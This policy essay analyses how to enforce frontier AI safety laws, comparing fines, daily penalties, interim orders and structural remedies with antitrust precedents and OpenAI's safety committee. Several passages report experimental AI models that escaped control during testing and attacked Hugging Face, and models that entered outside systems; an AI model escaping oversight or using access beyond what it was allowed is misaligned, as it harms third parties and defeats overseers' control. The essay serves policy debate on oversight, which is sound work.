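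The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* reproduces the text), rising to 20% for a repeat infringement within eight years, according to The Art of Service's *EU Digital Markets Act*. The act regulates large platforms, not AI safety, but it shows how large a fine EU legislators are willing to authorize.

Evasion is profitable when the gain *G* exceeds *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of a sanction and *F* is its size. The last column below gives the gain above which evasion is profitable if *p* is 0.5 and a company with $10 billion in annual revenue receives the maximum penalty for one violation.

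| Law | Maximum penalty | Who decides | Evasion pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | $500,000 |
| New York and Illinois laws, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | $500,000 for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission | $150 million |
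| Digital Markets Act | 10% of turnover, or 20% for a repeat | European Commission | $500 million, or $1 billion |

A model that earns $10 million a week makes $500,000 in less than nine hours. The EU's maximum fines are much higher, but authorities seldom impose them. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the first fines under the Digital Markets Act were well below the limit, and expects later ones to be much higher. Apple's €500 million fine was about 0.15% of its annual revenue. At that rate, the company in the table would pay $15 million, and evasion would be profitable if it was worth more than $7.5 million.

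### Counting violations

The state laws would deter much larger gains if courts counted many violations. California would have to prove more than 200 violations to deter a gain of $100 million at *p* = 0.5. New York would have to prove 68 if the court treated every violation after the first in the same case as a "subsequent" one, which the law does not settle.

The maximum penalty for OpenAI's missing risk tiers would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. The company released three models without publishing tiers. Its governance framework covers four categories of risk but does not yet define tiers for one of them, harmful manipulation. If a court found a breach and counted one violation per model, the maximum would be $3 million. Counting one per category for each model would raise it to $12 million, or $9 million if the court left out harmful manipulation. Counting one per model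 per day would add $3 million a day once all three were on the market.

SB 53 does not say which method to use. Federal law is clearer about FTC orders, and treats each day of continuing disobedience as a separate violation. New York's law has a daily penalty, but it is only $1,000 and applies only to developers that fail to file a statement of ownership and contact details or to correct a false one, according to the New York State Senate's text. Developers could argue that legislators who wrote one daily penalty would have written others if they had wanted them.

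Small penalties per violation can add up. California's unfair competition law, under which the state is suing OpenAI, caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A simpler way for an AI safety law to ensure that penalties add up would be to state that each day of a continuing breach is a new violation.

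### What each instrument changes

Instruments other than fines can also make evasion unprofitable by reducing the gain, shortening the delay or making a sanction more likely. In the table, *T* is the time until a ruling.

| Instrument | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-time fine | Raises *F* | The firm can budget for it |
| Daily penalty | Makes *F* grow with delay | Often starts only after a ruling |
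| Surrender of gains | Takes back *G* | Someone has to calculate the gain |
| Interim order | Cuts *T*, and so *G* | May hold back a safe model |
| Signed certification by executives | Adds a personal sanction | May produce more paperwork than checking |
| Longer or stricter order after a breach | Raises *p* and *F* for the next breach | Leaves the first one cheap |
| Reversed burden of proof | Raises *p* | May punish honest firms with poor records |

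The starting date of a daily penalty matters as much as its size. Under the Digital Markets Act, the maximum is 5% of average daily turnover, according to Prighter. That would be about $1.4 million a day for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, more than SB 53's maximum for an entire violation. But Macfarlanes reports that Apple had 60 days after the Commission's ruling before such penalties could begin. If a firm gains $2 million a day from a breach, the ruling takes 400 days, and the firm complies 60 days later, it will have earned $920 million and owe no daily penalty, whatever the rate. The threat of a daily penalty therefore gives the firm no reason to comply before day 460.

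Surrender of gains avoids some of this, because a firm that delays also has more to give back. It works best when the gain is visible, as with a commission on sales. The gain from skipping a safety test is the profit from releasing early, plus the value of any customers who stay. A court could estimate the early profit from the model's revenue between its release and the date a proper test would have finished. It would still need to add a fine, because firms keep their gains whenever they aren't caught.

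Reversing the burden of proof is fair when the developer controls the evidence. If a framework requires a test and the developer cannot produce the results, a court could presume that nobody ran the test. Making the developer prove that its model is safe would be much harsher, because no test can show that a model lacks every dangerous ability.

### Acting before the final ruling

EU legislators intended enforcement of the Digital Markets Act to be faster than ordinary antitrust cases, but the first two fines came 13 months after the Commission opened proceedings (Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth*). If an AI case took as long, few people might still be using the model by the time it ended. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra seven months later, with GPT-5.6 in between.

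The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for AI Act cases, is the strongest answer so far to slow enforcement. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if it finds a prima facie breach, meaning one that appears likely on a first look at the evidence.

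An interim order will sometimes delay a safe model. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that the delay would prevent, and *C* the cost of delaying a safe model. The order is worth making when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If a four-week delay costs $40 million and the harm would be $1 billion, SB 53's property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, a 4% chance of that harm is enough to justify the order. The required probability rises quickly if the order continues, because the cost of delay, *C*, grows every week. The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures, so developers have reason to want a limit and a quick hearing before any extension.

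California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53. Even the European power might have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not put them on the market.

### Microsoft's daily penalty

The Commission's 2008 penalty on Microsoft is a good test of a fine that grows with delay. In 2004 the Commission had ordered Microsoft to give competitors, on reasonable terms, the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. In November 2005 it warned that Microsoft could owe up to €2 million a day from mid-December if the company still had not complied. Days before the final finding could therefore count towards the penalty, unlike the days Apple spent waiting for its ruling.

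After the 2006 fine for inadequate documents, the dispute turned to how much Microsoft could charge. Microsoft first asked competitors to pay 2.98% of their product revenue for the secret technical information. In May 2007, after the Commission had sent formal objections, Microsoft cut the rate to 0.5% for sales in Europe. That October, a month after it lost a major appeal, it switched to a one-time fee of €10,000.

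In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for charging unreasonable prices over 488 days. An EU court reduced the fine to €860 million in 2012. The original fine was about €1.8 million a day, or roughly 2% of Microsoft's daily revenue at the time.

Competitors got the information far more cheaply, and Microsoft made both price cuts while its potential penalty was growing. But Microsoft was also facing formal objections and then a court defeat, so the daily penalty may not have prompted the cuts. It also did not know the final amount until after it had complied. A fixed daily rate, announced in advance, would have given it a clearer reason to comply sooner.

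Even as the penalty grew, Microsoft took more than three and a half years after the 2004 decision to offer terms that the Commission accepted. The penalty also did not prevent Microsoft's browser choice screen from failing later. If that failure was a technical error, as Microsoft said, no fine could have deterred it directly, but a larger one might have persuaded managers to check that the screen was working.

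### Facebook's two orders

The FTC's first case against Facebook ended without a fine. The agency alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled, and the final order of August 2012 banned misleading statements about privacy. It also required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

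Facebook's main privacy settings page had told users that apps their friends used could also receive their data. According to the FTC's later complaint, Facebook removed this disclosure about four months after the order became final. In 2017 the outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The following year, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users through one such app.

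In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting the allegations. The penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty in the world at that time. But it was less than three months of Facebook's profits and came almost seven years after the alleged breaches began. Facebook's shares rose the day news of the deal emerged, which suggests investors had feared something worse.

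The settlement added a stricter 20-year order. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter. A false certification could bring personal civil and criminal penalties. Certification gives an executive a strong reason to ask subordinates whether the company is complying, and makes it harder to plead ignorance if it is not.

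Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's business model unchanged and released its executives from liability for earlier breaches of the order. The release weakened the threat of personal liability just as the FTC was introducing it. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also breached the new order, which Meta denied. The FTC evidently did not think that the $5 billion penalty and the certification had solved the problem, though its allegation does not prove that the penalty failed.

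### Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder

The FTC first issued an order without a fine, then imposed a fine and a stricter order. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* developed a general theory of such escalation, with sanctions arranged in a pyramid. A regulator usually starts at the base with persuasion, then moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking a firm's licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

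The case for escalating enforcement comes partly from game theory. Well-meaning firms stop cooperating if the regulator punishes every error harshly, while firms that want to cheat will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Starting gently and escalating when a firm is defiant lets the regulator treat the two kinds of firm differently without knowing in advance which is which. Most cases should end with the milder measures, because firms can see that harsher ones come next.

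Escalating penalties require a credible maximum. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a firm that would rather pay that than comply faces nothing worse unless the state can treat one breach as many violations. But a maximum penalty that is too drastic may not be credible either. A regulator that can only shut a company down will hesitate to do so over a missing test, and the company knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend several levels of penalty, each severe enough to influence firms but mild enough that regulators will use it.

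The agency must also be able to escalate to stronger sanctions. It needs staff who can recognise a breach, money for a long case and political support when a powerful firm resists. The British panel had a strong sanction available but never used its power against misleading accounts. The US Justice Department also had a strong sanction for years before it acted against Live Nation. The European Commission can ask an AI developer for information, invite it to a structured dialogue, request specific measures and impose a fine. These steps resemble the pyramid much more closely than SB 53 does, but the Commission's power to fine under the AI Act dates only from August 2026.

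A regulator that cooperates with a firm can become too close to it. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. None of the three state AI laws goes that far, and Wilson Sonsini notes that those of New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits.

Gradual escalation also assumes that a regulator can safely wait for a first offence and learn from it. That is reasonable for a late report, but not when a developer is about to release a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. Braithwaite presumes that regulators should start with the mildest response, but allows an exception for serious danger. An interim order would let an AI regulator start with a stronger response.

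### Using older laws against broken promises

California's strongest sanctions may lie outside SB 53. In its November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack, the state argues that OpenAI both endangered and misled the public. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that they had already escaped. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

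OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Similar problems at other labs are relevant to how hard the models are to control, but they are a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

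Federal law also bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces the ban. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something important to their decisions. On this theory, a developer that publicly promises a safeguard and secretly omits it can break the law even if no statute required the safeguard. The FTC's first Facebook case rested on similar broken promises about privacy.

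In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies received similar demands. The subpoenas do not establish that either company deceived anyone.

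The deception theory has limits. A developer can still withdraw a promise openly or qualify it with words such as "where appropriate", as it can under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. A company could argue that few customers choose a chatbot because of its developer's testing policy. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* ended the agency's main way of making such companies return money. The first case may therefore produce only an order, and the company would face large penalties only if it broke that order.

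People injured by an AI system may also be able to sue the developer for negligence. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, explains that courts often judge negligence partly by what similar companies do. If most leading developers adopt a precaution and experts consider it sensible, a court may treat it as part of reasonable care, so even a developer that never promised it could be liable. Damages could be far larger than SB 53's penalties, but they would come only after the safety duty had failed to prevent an injury, and the victims would have to show that the missing precaution caused it.

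### When heavy penalties backfire

Large penalties can make a developer less willing to look for its own failures. Anthropic had to search its own logs to discover that its models had entered outside systems. If each incident could have cost it $100 million, its lawyers would have had a reason to discourage the search. Fear of penalties may also lead staff to keep their doubts out of writing or hide them behind legal privilege.

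Penalties can also make public documents less informative. OpenAI's candour about its cybersecurity clause already gave its critics something to use against it, and with more money at stake, the next developer might say less. The problem is worse when companies write their own obligations. If California raised SB 53's maximum penalty to $100 million but changed nothing else, developers could replace firm promises in their frameworks with statements of intent, and breaches would become rarer because developers had promised less.

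A higher *F* may lower *p*. Courts may want stronger proof before imposing a ruinous fine, and an agency may settle to avoid a long legal dispute. If doubling the penalty halves the chance of imposing it, the expected penalty stays the same.

These are good arguments against punishing every failure severely, but weaker ones against punishing concealment. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a law can encourage offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence, by setting the penalty for a reported offense at about what the offender would expect to pay for staying silent. Suppose the penalty for a hidden incident is $100 million and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it. The expected penalty for silence is $10 million, so a developer that cares only about money will report if the penalty for a reported incident is slightly lower.

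American aviation has offered leniency for self-reported violations since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for incidents that a developer finds and reports promptly, and reserve the heaviest penalties for false reports, destroyed records and conduct that continues after a regulator has told the developer to stop.

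## Structural alternatives and the limits of the antitrust comparison

Higher penalties make evasion more expensive, but the developer still decides what to test and when to release. Many antitrust scholars have given up on supervising such decisions and would change the firm's structure instead. Kwoka (2024) writes in *Revisiting Structural Remedies* that rules against profitable conduct "will predictably elicit efforts to circumvent them". Most competition authorities now say they strongly prefer structural remedies.

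A break-up would do little for AI safety. Splitting a frontier developer in two would create two companies with the same reason to release early, and each would face one more competitor. A more useful idea is Hart's point that whoever owns an asset decides whatever a contract leaves out. A structural remedy for AI safety would move a particular decision to someone who does not profit from the release. There are at least four ways to do this.

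| Arrangement | Decision that leaves the developer | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an outside body before release | Whether to release a model | Training, internal use and much of the evidence |
| Independent evaluators | Which tests to run and what the results mean | Access to the model and the response to a bad result |
| Licensed private regulators | Which detailed safety methods to follow | Which regulator to hire |
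| A board committee that can stop a release | Whether a release goes ahead if the committee objects | Most of what the committee hears |

### When a divestiture fails

The US Justice Department's 2020 merger manual, since withdrawn, called structural remedies "clean and certain" (quoted in Davis Polk 2023). Kwoka has reassessed these remedies and is much less confident in them. A company that must sell part of its business helps to design the sale, knows more about the assets than the agency does, and gains if the new competitor is weak. *Courting Chaos in Market Competition* argues that the company therefore has a reason to choose the weakest buyer the agency will accept and to hand over poor assets.

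Kwoka also finds that some widely cited studies of divestitures used weak methods and inconsistent definitions of success. An early FTC study found that the divested assets were still in the market in 75% of cases, but Kwoka (2018) notes that it did not evaluate the effect on competition. Kwoka's list of disappointing divestitures includes those in the Ticketmaster merger, so the conduct terms may not have been that deal's only problem.

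The best-known failure involved supermarkets. Albertsons and Safeway agreed to sell 168 stores to settle charges that their merger would harm competition in 130 local markets (FTC, *In the Matter of Cerberus Institutional Partners V, LP*). Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 of them. It went bankrupt within months, and Albertsons bought back 54 of the stores (Khan, 2025, *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*). Haggen then planned to sell 29 of its last 32 core stores to Albertsons, a deal that would take Haggen from 164 stores to none in less than a year and a half (Pacific Coast Business Times, *Haggen to sell remaining grocery stores*).

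Haggen sued Albertsons, alleging that it had sabotaged the transfer. Albertsons denied it and the companies settled, so no court decided whether Albertsons had acted in bad faith. Haggen's ninefold expansion might have ruined it even without sabotage.

Khan, who chaired the FTC, drew on this failure to defend the agency for rejecting a similar plan when Kroger tried to buy Albertsons. The proposed buyer was a wholesaler that ran only 25 grocery stores. It would have received a mixture of assets instead of a complete business and, for a time, would have had to go through Kroger to change its own prices. A federal judge also found the plan inadequate.

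A new AI safety body could have the same faults. It might be too small for its task, have no record of assessing frontier models, and depend on developers for access and computing power. In *Fix It or Forget It*, Kwoka and Waller propose that agencies refuse all conduct remedies in merger cases and consider only structural changes that the companies have made, or at least committed to, before they file. The AI equivalent would be to have an evaluator staffed and working before the developer trains the model to be assessed.

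### Approval, evaluation and licensing

**Requiring approval before release** would give developers a reason to hand over convincing evidence quickly, because each week of argument would cost them money. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can sell a model while officials argue about whether it followed its framework.

The approving body could still end up endorsing the developer's own assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A developer could also present a new model as an upgrade of an already approved one, much as Google relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro when it upgraded Deep Think.

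Approval before release also comes too late for models that do damage inside the company or escape from it, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did during testing. An earlier check would help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If an outsider had to approve those documents, developers would need outside permission to continue training as well as to release a model. The paper does not propose outside approval. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, but evaluation alone would not let those institutions block a release.

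Independent evaluators would choose the tests and interpret the results, so the developer could not pick an easy benchmark. Paying them from a common fund would remove much of the conflict of interest that affects auditors. But a developer could still give them an early version of the model, or too little time, and then release the model whatever they found. The law would need to attach a consequence to their findings, such as a presumption against release after a bad result. Otherwise, the developer would still decide what to do about any danger they identified.

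Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed **licensed private regulators**. As Gallagher describes it, the government would define the outcomes it wants, then license and oversee competing private bodies that develop the technical methods for achieving them. This could bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire, and the methods could change faster than a statute can.

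Competition between regulators is also the main weakness. If developers can choose their regulator, a lenient one will attract customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to risky ones. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one client could ruin a regulator, and the government might hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if few others were available.

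Gallagher compares the idea to American accounting, in which a private nonprofit writes the standards and a federal agency oversees it. But accounting has only one such standard-setter, so companies cannot shop for another. A single standard-setter would give up some benefits of competition, but it is probably the better model for a market this small.

### OpenAI's safety committee

A board committee is the cheapest of the four structures, and OpenAI already has one. The company began as a nonprofit and in 2025 wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and reviewed the plan. In October 2025 both declined to object after OpenAI accepted the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's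 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
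- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information.
- Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also stay off the corporation's board.

These terms avoid two weaknesses of the company's safety frameworks. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. Even if OpenAI adopts a convenient reading of a threshold, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, the committee can still stop the release if it thinks the model is dangerous.

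But the text leaves ways to weaken the arrangement. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a material reduction in its special share rights, but the memorandum does not expressly give the attorney general a veto. A material change to the committee's authority also requires only advance notice. The nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it keeps those special shares, and its own board may give them up. Neither document defines "safety and security". OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring.

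Opinions on the committee differed from the start. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for it (Route Fifty, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

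Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. This is some evidence against Weissman's view, but nobody has published the reasons for the delays or how long they lasted.

The committee can act only on what it knows. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified at the same trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). That release was in 2022, long before the new terms. In June 2026, however, OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to one of the company's evaluations and advised that stopping it "was not required",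 weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The public does not know whether the committee heard about these warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has any dedicated staff to look for such signs.

The two boards also had nearly the same members, and Kolter was the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, announced his appointment to the nonprofit's board and the safety committee in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). If Christiano stays off the corporation's board, OpenAI has met Delaware's condition of two separate directors. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.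 An outside expert serves the requirement's purpose at least as well, so the attorney general would have little reason to insist on that narrower reading.

Money may influence even the nonprofit, whose stake in the corporation was worth close to $200 billion in September. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission, but a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also reduces how much the nonprofit can give away. The nonprofit's formal power may also fail under pressure. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

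### Harm that cannot be undone

The case for moving decisions out of the firm depends partly on how well the antitrust comparison holds. Antitrust harm is often reversible, and the authority can usually try again if a remedy fails. A court can order refunds for overpriced tickets, and a judge who finds Apple's fee too high can lower it. But some harm lasts, and Khan writes that communities in four western states were still suffering from the Albertsons-Safeway failure a decade later.

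Some AI harms would leave no chance to try again. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these numbers as subjective beliefs, not outputs of a precise model. Even if the three-year figure were ten times too high, the risk would still be 1.5%.

The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case for approval requirements, interim orders and other checks that apply before harm occurs. Fines become less useful because there may be nobody left to punish. The antitrust record also becomes more worrying, since a remedy that fails half the time is tolerable only if the authority can replace it.

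However, most AI failures so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, have been recoverable. Requiring approval for every model would impose large costs to prevent harm that ordinary liability could handle. The argument for approval applies to the few models that might cause an irreversible disaster. For late reports or missing documents, the kind of penalties that antitrust authorities use are enough.

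### Tests without a settled theory of harm

Competition law has an established account of what counts as harm and how to measure it. In the Kroger case, economists estimated each company's share of each local market and compared it with published thresholds. They found that the merger would still be presumptively illegal in more than 1,000 supermarket markets even if the sale of stores went perfectly. Economists dispute such calculations, but they agree on roughly what they are trying to measure.

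Nothing comparable exists for loss of control. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. More recently, the company proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards at a series of shared thresholds before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it left open where the first threshold should be and how to pass it.

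The lack of a reliable test is a serious objection to outside approval, because an official could block harmless models for months or approve a dangerous one. But the developer relies on the same poor tests, and if it makes the decision, it can resolve every doubt in its own favour. Poor tests are therefore a good reason not to write fixed loss-of-control thresholds into a statute, but a much weaker reason to let the company decide doubtful cases.

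An approving body could respond to the uncertainty by allowing a limited release first and expanding it as evidence accumulates. Fixed thresholds are more practical for cyberattacks because testers can see whether a model breaks into a system.

### Developers' own interest in safety

Because developers share the public's interest in avoiding a disaster, regulators should expect more honest cooperation from them than antitrust authorities get from monopolists. This supports consulting developers when writing rules and treating them leniently when they report their own failures.

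The shared interest is incomplete, however, because a company cannot lose more money than it has. If a release has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, the public's expected loss is $50 billion, but a company worth $500 billion has an expected loss of at most $5 billion. A release that earns $20 billion is then profitable on average for the company and very bad for everyone else. Managers who fear for their own lives will be more careful than this calculation implies, but only if they believe the danger is real.

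A developer that fears losing ground to competitors can sincerely want a safety rule for the whole industry and still cut corners while others do. This is a reason to prefer duties that bind all frontier developers at once over promises each company makes separately. Christiano likewise thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. Governments would probably have to lead it, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law.

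The shared interest in avoiding disaster also does little to encourage compliance with duties that mainly expose a company to embarrassment or expense. When a developer has to publish a bad test result or report an incident that hurt nobody, its incentives are much closer to a monopolist's, and customers and competitors are rarely in a position to complain.
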